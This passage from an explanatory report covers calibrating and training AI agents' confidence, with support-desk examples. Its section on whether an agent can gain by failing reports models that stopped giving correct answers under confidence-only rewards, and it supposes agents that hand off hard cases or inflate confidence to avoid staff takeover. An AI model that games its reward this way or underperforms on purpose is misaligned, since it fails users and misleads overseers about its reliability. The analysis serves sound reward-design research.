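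Well-calibrated confidence scores can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemma3-12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly, and Platt scaling brought its ECE to 0.05. But its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence scores barely helped identify the wrong answers.

Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly, because its flat steps give different raw scores the same value. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from about 20 to about 5. Merging scores can remove some wrongly ordered pairs, but it also discards distinctions that may have been useful.

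### Recalibrated confidence on τ²-bench

In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) recalibrated a support agent's stated confidence. They ran Gemma 4 31B on airline, retail and telecom cases from τ²-bench. At every step, the agent stated the probability that it would eventually complete the task. Of 278 runs, 201 ended with a clear outcome, and 44% of those succeeded.

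The agent's stated confidence clustered at 90%, 95% and 100%. Raghu and colleagues split the runs in half, fitted a Platt map to each half, and used it to correct the scores in the other half. The maps turned 90% into 33%, 95% into 34% and 100% into 47%. Setting $a \approx -0.82$ and $b \approx 0.05$ in the formula above reproduces all three values. Because $b$ is so close to zero, the agent's stated confidence has little effect on the corrected score.

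| | Raw confidence | After Platt scaling | Base rate for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −6.35 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

The log score, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Recalibration improved it by 5.67 nats, so the corrected forecasts gave the actual outcomes about 290 times as much probability, taking a geometric average. AUROC fell slightly, by 0.01, and only because the two halves had slightly different recalibration maps.

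The 290-fold gain is due more to the raw scores' extreme overconfidence than to the quality of the corrected scores. A failure after a forecast of 100% would have a log score of minus infinity, so Raghu and colleagues capped forecasts at 99.9999%, which gives each such failure a score of −13.8 nats. If the agent had stated 95% every time, its average log score would have been about −1.7 nats, and recalibration could have gained only about 1 nat. The Brier score, which penalizes confident failures less severely, improved from 0.53 to 0.24.

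On both scores, the corrected confidence is barely better than giving every case the base rate, and on the log score it leads by only 0.008 nats. A company would learn that "100%" from this agent means a little less than an even chance. That would be important to know before relying on the agent, but it would do little to help staff choose which cases to check. Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents had the same problem, although Platt scaling reduced GPT's ECE far more than a bug-finding prompt did.

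### Scoring confidence at every step

The log scores in the table cover every statement of confidence in a run, not just the last. Raghu and colleagues call this measure the Trajectory Proper Score:

$$\text{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, S(F_t, Y)$$

$F_t$ is the confidence stated at step $t$, and $Y$ is 1 if the task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, such as the log score, where higher is better. The weights $w_t$ are positive and add up to 1. By default they decline over the run, so four steps get weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Early steps count most because inaccurate confidence there can affect every later step.

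This score rewards truthful confidence at every step. Let $q_t$ be the true chance of eventual success, given everything that has happened up to step $t$. With the log score, the expected score for that step is

$$q_t \ln F_t + (1-q_t)\ln(1-F_t)$$

which is highest when $F_t = q_t$. Each step adds its own term to the total, so an agent that misstates its confidence at one step can't make up for it at another.

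Scoring the average of an agent's confidence statements, instead of scoring each statement separately, can reward exaggeration. Suppose a case starts with a 50% chance of success, and a lookup then raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. A truthful agent's average is 60% or 40%, which is 10 points off either way. If the agent exaggerates its second statement to 90% or 10%, its average is 70% or 30%, which matches the true chance and improves its expected Brier score.

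ECE doesn't measure how well a score separates correctly handled cases from mishandled ones, so agent A from the opening example had a perfect ECE after remapping even though all its scores were the same.

The same thing happened with real agent data. In the τ²-bench table, the base rate has the best ECE. Raghu and colleagues also tested the agent's last statement of confidence on its own, which is closest to what a company would get by asking once at the end of a case. After Platt scaling, that statement had an ECE of 0.001 and an AUROC of 0.53.

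The trajectory score is a better test of honest probabilities than ECE or AUROC, but it combines calibration and discrimination in one number. Its default weights also suit warnings during a conversation more than checks on closed cases. A company reviewing closed cases would still want the AUROC of the final score.

### Cases with no recorded outcome

Outcomes are sometimes missing, and the cases without them may differ from the rest. Raghu and colleagues tested an agent in WebShop, a simulated online shop where it searches for products to buy, and limited each run to 30 steps. Of the 308 runs left after some exclusions, 163 finished and 145 reached the limit, so it is unknown whether the agent would have succeeded in those 145. The unfinished runs were about three times as long as the finished ones, which suggests that their tasks were harder. The agent's average confidence was almost the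 same in both groups.

Leaving out the 145 runs would therefore test the agent's confidence mostly on easier tasks. The alternative is to score each unfinished run both as a success and as a failure, and weight the results by the chance that it would have succeeded:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{Z} w_t\,\big[\,q_Z\, S(F_t,1) + (1-q_Z)\,S(F_t,0)\,\big]$$

$Z$ is the step at which the run stopped, and $q_Z$ is the chance of success from there.

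This works only if, for a given task, the stopping point does not depend on when the run would have finished. Also, given everything that happened up to that point, the fact that the run stopped must not help predict whether it would have succeeded. A limit fixed in advance plausibly meets both conditions. Raghu and colleagues excluded another 192 runs that stopped because the agent wrote garbled output, since garbled output is itself a sign of trouble.

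Because $q_Z$ was unknown for the WebShop runs, the analysis set it to zero, which treats every unfinished run as a failure. This raised the average log score for stated confidence from −0.82 to −0.66, although the agent hadn't improved. Its recalibrated stated confidence averaged 38%, so it scored well on runs counted as failures. Confidence based on token probabilities averaged 70%, and its log score fell by about 2 nats.

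They tested the zero assumption, which treats a stopped run as a failure, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches. They restarted stopped runs from where they had ended, up to ten times each, and got usable results for 87 runs. On average, 24% of the continuations succeeded. About two thirds of the runs never succeeded, but 23% succeeded in more than half of their continuations. The assumption is therefore a fair guess for most runs but badly wrong for a sizeable minority.

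Raghu and colleagues didn't study customers who disappear, so applying their conditions to a support desk is an inference. A case that closed yesterday may have no known outcome because the refund hasn't had time to arrive. That outcome is missing because of timing, much as with the step limit. But a customer who leaves because the agent was useless breaks the assumption, as garbled output does, because the failure itself causes the outcome to be missing.

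The resulting error can be large. Suppose an agent handles 800 of 1,000 cases correctly, and the company learns the outcome of 60% of the successes but only 30% of the failures. It then has 480 known successes and 60 known failures, a success rate of 89%. A map fitted to these cases would be about 9 points too high on average, and testing it on other cases with known outcomes would not reveal the error.

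Checking a random sample avoids this, as long as the company finds the outcome of every case in the sample. The company can also use the checked cases to train a separate model that estimates the missing outcomes. Raghu and colleagues recommend keeping this model apart from the confidence score being tested, because otherwise the score would partly be checked against itself.

### Adding information from the whole trajectory

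Remapping can't separate cases that have the same score, but additional information can. Agent A gave all 1,000 of its cases the same score. Suppose the company also checks for failed tool calls and finds that 95% of the 700 cases without one succeeded, but only 45% of the other 300 did. Giving the first group a score of 0.95 and the second 0.45 raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.83, the same as agent B's, without changing the scores agent A reports.

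Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, give the general reason. The best possible Brier score for a set of features $\phi$ is the variance in outcomes that remains once the features are known. If $\phi$ includes the old score $s$, then

$$E\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid \phi)\big] \;\le\; E\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid s)\big]$$

Extra features therefore never make the best possible prediction worse, and they improve it if they contain new information about the outcome. But a model fitted to a limited number of past cases can predict much less accurately than the best possible model, and useless features can make its predictions worse.

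Their method calculates 48 features from the token probabilities and the length of a run:

| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Changes between steps | 19 | Whether confidence rises steadily or suddenly drops |
| First and last steps | 14 | How spread out the token probabilities are at the start and end |
| Stability | 10 | How much confidence varies within steps |
| Structure | 5 | Number of steps, tokens per step |

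A logistic model then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. This is Platt scaling with 48 inputs instead of one. One version keeps all the features but penalises large weights. The reduced version sets many weights to zero, keeping about 5 features on one dataset and 23 on another. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because they had at most 500 runs per dataset. With 100 to 400 runs of factual questions, the logistic model made smaller and more consistent errors than neural networks trained for the same purpose.

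They tested it on eight datasets of factual questions, maths, expert-level questions and general assistant tasks. None involved customer service. The agents could search the web and run code, and an LLM judge compared their answers with the correct ones. The table shows three of the datasets: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HLE (very hard expert questions).

| Score | SimpleQA: ECE / AUROC | GPQA: ECE / AUROC | HLE: ECE / AUROC |
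|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.12 / 0.66 | 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.61 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.10 / 0.70 | 0.42 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.60 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 0.07 / 0.70 | 0.14 / 0.61 | 0.44 / 0.63 |
| Whole trajectory, reduced version | 0.07 / 0.75 | 0.10 / 0.71 | 0.03 / 0.64 |

(Temperature scaling shouldn't change AUROC. The small differences probably come from combining maps fitted to different parts of the data.)

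The most striking calibration gain, a drop in ECE from 0.44 to 0.03 on HLE, is probably not due to the extra features. The Brier score suggests that the agent got only about a tenth of the questions right. Temperature scaling can't lower scores past 50%, so its ECE was bound to stay at roughly 0.4. Platt scaling of a single score could probably have closed most of the gap, but Zhang and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

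The gains in AUROC are smaller but more informative, because no remapping could have produced them. The whole-trajectory model beat each dataset's best single score by about 0.05 on SimpleQA, 0.06 on GPQA and 0.02 on HLE. The reduced version's AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 across the eight datasets.

Zhang and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.84 on seven of the datasets combined, but this figure is harder to interpret because the agent did far better on some datasets than others. A model can therefore score well just by recognising which dataset a run came from. A model using only the five structural features reached 0.78 on the combined data. As on the simulated service desks, much of the predictive information seems to come from the length of a run.

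A support company could not use the method unchanged with agents that don't reveal their token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues give Anthropic's Claude models as an example. Without those probabilities, only the five structural features would remain. The company could add other features, such as failed tool calls, repeated lookups, or whether the agent read the order back after changing it. These would probably help detect cases where the agent visibly struggled or left out an action, but not cases where it returned the wrong item without any sign of trouble.

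### Using a fitted model on new tasks

A model fitted to one kind of task sometimes works on another. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on one dataset and applied it unchanged to others.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE: transferred / trained on the test task | AUROC: transferred / trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.07 / 0.08 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.63 / 0.71 |
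| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.50 / 0.03 | 0.65 / 0.64 |

The last row is the most useful for a company starting with a new type of case. The agent answered most of the MMLU-Pro exam questions correctly but got nearly all of HLE wrong. The model trained on MMLU-Pro ranked the HLE runs as well as one trained on HLE, but its probabilities were about 50 points off. A modest number of HLE outcomes would probably have been enough to correct them. In the second row, the ranking also got worse, and remapping the probabilities could not fix that.

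Zhang and colleagues also trained a general model on seven datasets and tested it on the eighth, GAIA. Its ECE was better than that of a model trained on GAIA (0.12 against 0.14), but its AUROC was worse (0.65 against 0.69). Its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. Given these results, their description of it as a possible "universal reliability layer" for agents is too generous.

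### When the agent, the policy or the customers change

A map from raw to corrected confidence scores is fitted to past cases, so it can become inaccurate when a company replaces the model behind its agent, changes its refund policy or starts getting different requests.

The easiest change to correct is a new base rate. If successes and failures still look the way they used to, and only their proportions have changed, the company can shift every score by the same amount in log-odds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this correction:

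$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the old base rate, $\pi'$ the new one, $p$ the old score and $p'$ the corrected one. If the agent's success rate rises from 80% to 90%, a score of 80% becomes 90%, and a score of 45% becomes 65%.

A new model can change more than the base rate. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a program that reads unfinished coding runs and predicts whether they will succeed. Cao trained it on nine agents, calibrated it with Platt scaling and applied it to a tenth, repeating this until each of the ten agents had been the one left out. Overall, the program's confident predictions of success had an average predicted probability of 97%, and 95% of them were right. But for GPT-5 mini, only 78% were right. Correcting for that agent's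 base rate reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 19 points to 14.

Errors this large were not typical. When Cao applied the same program to pairs of new agents, the corrected errors for predictions of success typically differed by only about 2 points. Problems persisted with GPT-5 mini's predicted successes and Claude Opus 4.6's predicted failures. A company can't know in advance whether its next model will have similar problems. Cao's correction also used the new agent's actual success rate, which a company learns only after checking some outcomes.

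The meaning of a score can change even when the requests stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes how a new model may write in a style that an LLM judge favours, so the same score goes with worse answers. The paper suggests checking whether the average difference between outcomes and predictions is zero for the new model, and recalibrating if it isn't. A support company could run the same test on a random sample of closed cases, but passing it would show only that the predictions are right on average.

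A policy change can have the opposite effect, where conversations look the same but their outcomes differ. If a shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30 and the agent keeps using the old rule, a refund on day 45 becomes incorrect, but the agent may be just as confident as before. Only outcomes judged under the new policy would show the problem.

Requests, tools and retrieved documents can all change at once. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) allows for this drift by weighting some past cases more than others, but notes that no method can guarantee the same level of risk without an assumption about how old cases relate to new ones. Fitting a separate correction for each agent and type of case helps if there are enough outcomes. In Shen's tests of temperature scaling, using one temperature for everything left an average ECE of 0.157, and using a separate temperature for each task barely improved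 it. A separate temperature for each combination of model and task reduced it to 0.072.

A support desk can also update the map whenever new outcomes arrive. *MARGIN* (2026) compares several ways of doing this. After a switch from one set of exam questions to a harder one, continuously updated Platt scaling had an ECE of about 0.03, and any improvement from the more elaborate MARGIN method was within the margin of error. After two switches to harder coding tasks, updated Platt scaling still had ECEs of 0.15 and 0.13, and MARGIN lowered these by only about 0.02. At a support desk, outcomes can also take weeks to arrive, so an updated map may still describe the previous version of the agent.

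Rerunning a fixed set of test cases gives a faster warning. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that researchers who use language models to label data do this after every change of model version or settings, and pause or go back if the results get noticeably worse. A support company could do the same with simulated customers before releasing a new model, and update the correct answers whenever its policy changes. The test set would not show changes in what real customers ask for, so the company would still need to check a random sample of recent cases.

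## Training an agent to predict the final outcome

Recalibration and separately fitted prediction models use recorded outcomes without changing the agent. A company that can retrain its agent's model can also use those outcomes to teach the agent to state better probabilities. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tested this at the software company SAP. At every step of a task, the agent had to state the probability that the whole attempt would succeed.

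The probability that an agent will complete its task can be very different from the probability that its current step is right. A support agent may be almost certain that it has looked up the correct order and still have only a 60% chance of completing the exchange. Hathidara also argues that "the right step" is poorly defined in long tasks, because many routes can lead to the goal. It is much easier to establish whether the attempt reached the goal.

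### The single-answer method

Hathidara's method extends RLCR, the earlier reinforcement-learning method that Xuan and colleagues tried on their search agents. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, designed RLCR for questions with a single answer. The model gives an answer and a confidence $c$, and earns

$$R = Y - (c - Y)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ordinary reward is just $Y$. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each.

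| Questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Maths | Right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Maths | Right answers and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

These gains are large and came with almost no loss of accuracy, but they were smaller on unfamiliar material. On six other question sets, the HotpotQA model had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary training. A second model, trained only to judge the answers, did about as well on HotpotQA (AUROC 0.66) and better on maths (AUROC 0.78).

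Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two thirds of the HotpotQA training questions, so that the model would learn to reason about missing evidence. The test questions in the table kept both paragraphs, so the model can't have reached its AUROC of 0.69 just by noticing that one was missing.

### One result as the label for every step

A question gets its mark as soon as the model answers. In a longer task, the agent may take 30 steps before anyone knows whether it succeeded. Hathidara handles this as follows:

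1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At each step, it writes an action and a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that this attempt will succeed.
2. A program checks whether each attempt reached the goal, and sets $Y$ to 1 or 0.
3. That result becomes the label for every step of the attempt. If the attempt fails, a confidence of 70% at the first step counts as too high, even if the step itself was sensible.
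4. Each stated confidence earns a reward of $1-(c-Y)^2$.
5. Training compares each attempt's result and confidence rewards with the averages for the six attempts, and strengthens whatever did better than average.

The agent earns most from the confidence reward by reporting the true probability. If the real chance of success is $p$, given everything the agent has seen so far, the expected reward is

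$$p\,[1-(1-c)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-c^2] \;=\; 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c = p$. For example, if the chance of success is 30%, an agent averages 0.79 by reporting 30% and 0.43 by reporting 90%.

However, no agent trained on live attempts received this reward in its pure form. Hathidara added a small bonus to keep confidence from collapsing to 0% or 100%. The simplest version adds $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$, which is largest at 50%. The best report is then

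$$c = \frac{p + 0.2}{1.4}$$

so an attempt that is certain to fail should get 14%, and one that is certain to succeed should get 86%. Another version pays the agent for moving away from the average confidence of the six attempts, which encourages it to exaggerate differences. Neither bonus makes exact honesty the best policy.

### Training on recorded attempts

In the form of training that needs fewer resources, the agent learns from recorded attempts and takes no actions itself. Hathidara recorded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without further training, attempting each task once, then split the recordings into steps and labelled each step with the attempt's final result. The tasks came from ALFWorld (household chores described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated shop).

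| | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | AUROC of step number and output length alone | Trained confidence with those two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence belonged to successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step did, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times as often before training.

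These gains are much less impressive when compared with the third column, where a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. Conversation length was a similarly strong baseline in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests on simulated service desks. The last column shows that the trained confidence still contained some information after correcting for step number and output length, while the untrained agent's confidence was near chance after the same correction.

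The starting AUROCs were also low partly because the untrained agent often left out the confidence number, and the analysis then counted its confidence as 50%. On the steps where it did give a number, its AUROC was 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld. So some of the improvement came from the agent learning to give a number at all. The WebShop figures, which show the biggest gain, are based on only 18 to 23 successes.

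A company with access to token probabilities would have had a good alternative that needed no training. Before training, the average entropy of those probabilities predicted success with an AUROC of 0.74 in ALFWorld, better than the trained confidence, though it did slightly worse than the trained confidence in TextWorld and WebShop. After training, its AUROC in those two environments fell to 0.40 and 0.43, because entropy now tended to be lower on steps from failed attempts than on steps from successful ones.

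The exact scoring formula hardly mattered. On WebShop, training with six confidence rewards gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, while training with no confidence reward gave 0.56.

### Training on live attempts

Hathidara next trained the agent on its own attempts in ALFWorld, for 120 rounds of four tasks each, and tested it on 128 new tasks. The four versions of the confidence reward differed in the bonus and in how they weighted successes and failures. Hathidara rewarded a control agent for task success and for writing its confidence in the right format, but not for the confidence itself.

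| | Untrained | Control | Four confidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.14–0.16 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success among the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |

The drop in ECE mostly means that the agent learned how often it fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. That share is lower than the 20% success rate because failed attempts tend to have more steps. An agent that reported 6% confidence at every step would have had an ECE near zero, and ordinary recalibration could have produced much the same improvement.

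The bonus probably explains much of the calibration error that remained in the simplest version. When the chance of success is 6%, the best confidence to report under the formula above is 19%, and this version reported 16% on average.

The AUROC gains of 0.05 to 0.10 are modest but real, since recalibration can't produce them and the control agent improved by only 0.02. In the first three steps, always reporting the 20% base rate would give a Brier score of 0.16, and the trained agents did only slightly better.

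### Hard task, bad attempt or late step

Confidence can rank steps well for three unrelated reasons: it may reflect how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, or how close the attempt is to its end. An ordinary AUROC doesn't distinguish between them. Hathidara's most useful contribution is to separate them by changing which steps the AUROC compares.

| Comparison | What can raise the AUROC |
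|---|---|
| Any step of a success with any step of a failure | Task difficulty, attempt quality and position |
| The average confidence of different tasks | Task difficulty |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Attempt quality and position |
| The same, but only at the same step number | Attempt quality |

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how misleading the mixture can be. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting the first right nine times and the second right once. All ten answers to the first question have the same score, and all ten answers to the second have the same lower score. The AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 answers, but only 0.5 for either question alone, because the score doesn't distinguish that question's right answers from its wrong ones.

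Step number was a serious confounder in the live ALFWorld tests. When all steps counted, a score that simply fell with each step had an AUROC of 0.82 on the untrained agent's attempts, compared with 0.74 for the agent's confidence. This score also beat the confidence of all the trained agents. Over the first three steps, its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level, so step number has little effect on the early figures.

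| Live ALFWorld, AUROC | Untrained | Four confidence rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Within a task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Any attempt with any other, first step only | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |

The between-task AUROC rose for all four rewards, but only one increase was statistically significant. The within-task AUROC did not measurably improve. Before the experiment, Hathidara had chosen within-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main test, and no version passed it. Comparing attempts at the same step number also showed no significant gains.

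The clearest change after training was how early the agent recognised a hard task. In a test on 64 tasks, the untrained agent's most likely answer at the first step was 50% every time, and it ranked tasks well only after seeing how the environment responded. The trained agents could already rank them to some extent at the first step, before any response.

Even this gain is limited. If the agent attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, 36% of its attempts would succeed without training and 35–36% with training.

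The training method helps explain the result. When all six attempts at a task fail, their outcomes don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. A confidence of 30% then scores 0.91 and a confidence of 50% scores 0.75, so training pushes confidence down at every step for that task. The agent can learn to tell its attempts at a task apart only when some succeed and others fail. Training on recordings couldn't teach this directly because it used one attempt per task.

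The evidence for the negative finding is limited because the within-task changes come from only 7 to 13 tasks per reward. The 95% intervals reach no higher than about +0.06, which makes a large improvement unlikely, but intervals from so few tasks are unreliable.

The TextWorld results are weak evidence that the confidence reward taught the agent to recognise a bad attempt. On tasks that both agents sometimes solved, live training raised the within-task AUROC by 0.07 over the first three steps. But the trained agent's overall figure was only 0.51, up from 0.48, and the control agent reached 0.52.

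Other confidence signals show the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues compared four measures based on token probabilities in five models, using maths and science questions. In every model, every measure was better at identifying which questions the model tends to get right than which of its answers to a given question were right.

### One mishandled refund among many

For example, a company might handle 500 simple refunds, of which 95% go well, and 500 multi-item exchanges, of which 65% go well. Suppose the agent has learned only these rates, so it reports 95% confidence for every refund and 65% for every exchange.

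There are 800 successes and 200 failures, which make 160,000 pairs. The success has the higher score in 83,125 pairs (475 × 175), and another 68,750 are ties:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{83{,}125 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 68{,}750}{160{,}000} = 0.73$$

The scores are also perfectly calibrated. Staff would learn to concentrate on exchanges, which contain 175 of the 200 failures. But if they had time to check only 100 of the 500 exchanges, they would find about 35 failures, as many as if they had picked exchanges at random. The company could have got the same scores from a table of success rates by type of request, without training anything.

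A trained agent might do better than such a table. A "task" in ALFWorld is one puzzle, so the closest equivalent at a support desk is one customer's request rather than a whole category. An agent that has learned what makes requests hard could give lower scores to those worth checking, such as a refund for a customer with two credit cards on file or an order with two similar pairs of headphones.

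An agent trained to predict the final outcome still couldn't tell which of two equally ambiguous requests it had mishandled if it chose the right headphones in one and the wrong pair in the other. If both cases ran smoothly, they would get about the same score. To find the mistake, staff would have to check both, or the agent would need evidence that differs between them, such as an explicit confirmation from the customer.

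Before relying on a trained score, a company can test for this by calculating the AUROC separately for each type of request and comparing the results with the overall AUROC. On a simulated support desk, it can also run the same request several times.

### Can an agent gain by failing?

The confidence reward on its own gives an agent a reason to fail on purpose. An agent that honestly reports its chance of success, $p$, expects a reward of $1-p(1-p)$, which is 0.75 when $p$ is 50%. If it fails on purpose and reports 0%, it gets 1. It would also get 1 by making sure it succeeds and reporting 100%, but that is usually harder.

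Rewarding the result as well removes this incentive. The expected total for an honest agent becomes

$$p + 1 - p(1-p) = 1 + p^2$$

which always rises with the chance of success. Damani and colleagues prove that this works for any proper scoring rule whose penalties are bounded, if the reward for success is large enough. It fails for the log score. That penalty has no upper limit, so on a hard enough question a certain failure can pay better than a real attempt, however large the reward for success.

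Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models do exploit the weakness. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed two paragraphs at random.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
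| Right answers minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier penalty alone, the model stopped giving right answers. When the penalty is doubled, an attempt reported with its true chance of being correct, $p$, has an expected reward of $p(2p-1)$. This is negative when $p$ is below 50%, whereas an answer certain to be wrong, reported at 0% confidence, scores zero. Consistent with this incentive, the model lost proportionally more accuracy on harder questions. By the end of training, models sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

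The doubled penalty did almost no damage on one set of maths problems but cut accuracy to nearly zero on another. The single penalty is safe in theory, but it also failed badly for Xuan and colleagues. Their smallest search agent seems to have given up on most questions because hard ones earned so little reward.

Hathidara's live reward includes the result at full weight, so an agent shouldn't gain by failing on purpose, even with the simplest version's bonus. The agents showed no sign of doing so. Their success rate stayed between 19% and 20% in ALFWorld and rose from 15% to 26% in TextWorld. They also couldn't pick easier tasks, because the experiment assigned the tasks.

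A support agent has more ways to influence the outcome it predicts. If the company counts a handover as a failure, an agent rewarded too heavily for accurate confidence could hand over hard cases and report 0% confidence. If the company counts a handover as a success, the agent could hand over nearly everything and report 100%.

An agent's confidence score can also change the outcome it predicts. Proper scoring rules assume that a forecast doesn't affect what happens. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a prediction does affect the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) finds that proper scoring rules can even reward a forecaster for manipulating the event.

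Suppose staff take over every case scored below 70% and always fix it. If an agent with a 20% chance of succeeding alone reports 20%, staff rescue the case and the agent's reward is only $1-(0.2-1)^2 = 0.36$. A report of 69% would have earned 0.90, so the agent would learn to overstate its chances. To avoid this, a company could exclude the rescued cases from training, or label them by what the agent had done before staff stepped in. It would also have to let the agent finish some low-scored cases in a simulation, to learn how they would have ended without staff.

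### From household chores to refunds

Hathidara's agents used Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest commercial models. Each live result comes from a single training run. The 14-billion-parameter agent's AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, a change within the margin of error. WebShop was the environment closest to customer service, though no experiment included a real or simulated customer. Live training on WebShop was inconclusive because the agent succeeded in under 2% of attempts.

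Failure is also easier to see in the three environments than at a refund desk. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves ALFWorld and WebShop out of its main comparison for this reason. An ALFWorld attempt usually fails by running out of steps, and WebShop often prints the agent's score after the purchase. The confidence scores that models gave after these attempts had an average AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.72 on AppWorld, where a failed errand can look like a successful one. A false refund report resembles the AppWorld failures. Hathidara's early-step results avoid this problem, but a company reviewing closed cases needs a score from the end of the case.

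The same study gives some reason to expect more from larger models. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B with a method that uses past outcomes without retraining the model. After each task, the method looks up 50 similar earlier tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates how many succeeded. It then shows the model some of this record, prompts it for a new estimate, and averages the two numbers. On AppWorld, this raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.86.

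Zhang, Zhu and colleagues then compared only tasks that were equally hard for the other three models. The method still had an AUROC of 0.79, and the models' plain stated confidence scored about 0.05 lower. Larger models' predictions therefore seem to reflect more than the general difficulty of a task. But this test is looser than Hathidara's because it compares different tasks rather than repeated attempts at one, and a task that is easy for the other three models can still be hard for the one being tested.

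The record of outcomes has to come from an independent check. Outcomes labelled by a separate LLM judge that was right about 91% of the time worked nearly as well as true outcomes. When the labels came from the model's own most common answer, its confident mistakes were recorded as successes, and it later became more confident in such mistakes. A support agent that labels its own closed cases would probably also record mishandled cases as successes and become more confident when it mishandles similar ones.

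Live training would be harder to set up for support than for household chores. Six attempts at one refund require a simulated customer and a copy of the records, and the agent learns to tell successful attempts from failed ones only if some of the six fail. An agent that gets a routine request right 98% of the time will succeed in all six attempts about 89% of the time. Hathidara trained the smaller ALFWorld agent on 45 tasks chosen because it solved them only some of the time, and a company would need to find similar requests. Computing time is less of an obstacle, since each live ALFWorld run of the smaller agent took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

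## Deciding from a score when to hand a case to a person

A company that trusts its agent's confidence scores can let the agent handle high-scoring cases and hand the rest to staff. The right cutoff depends on the costs of mistakes and staff time.

### The handover rule

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent handles a case correctly, $L$ the loss from a wrong closing, and $H$ the cost of having a person handle the case. If the agent keeps the case, the expected loss is $(1-p)L$. If a person takes it and always gets it right, the cost is $H$. The company should therefore hand the case over when

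$$(1-p)\,L > H \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p < 1-\frac{H}{L}$$

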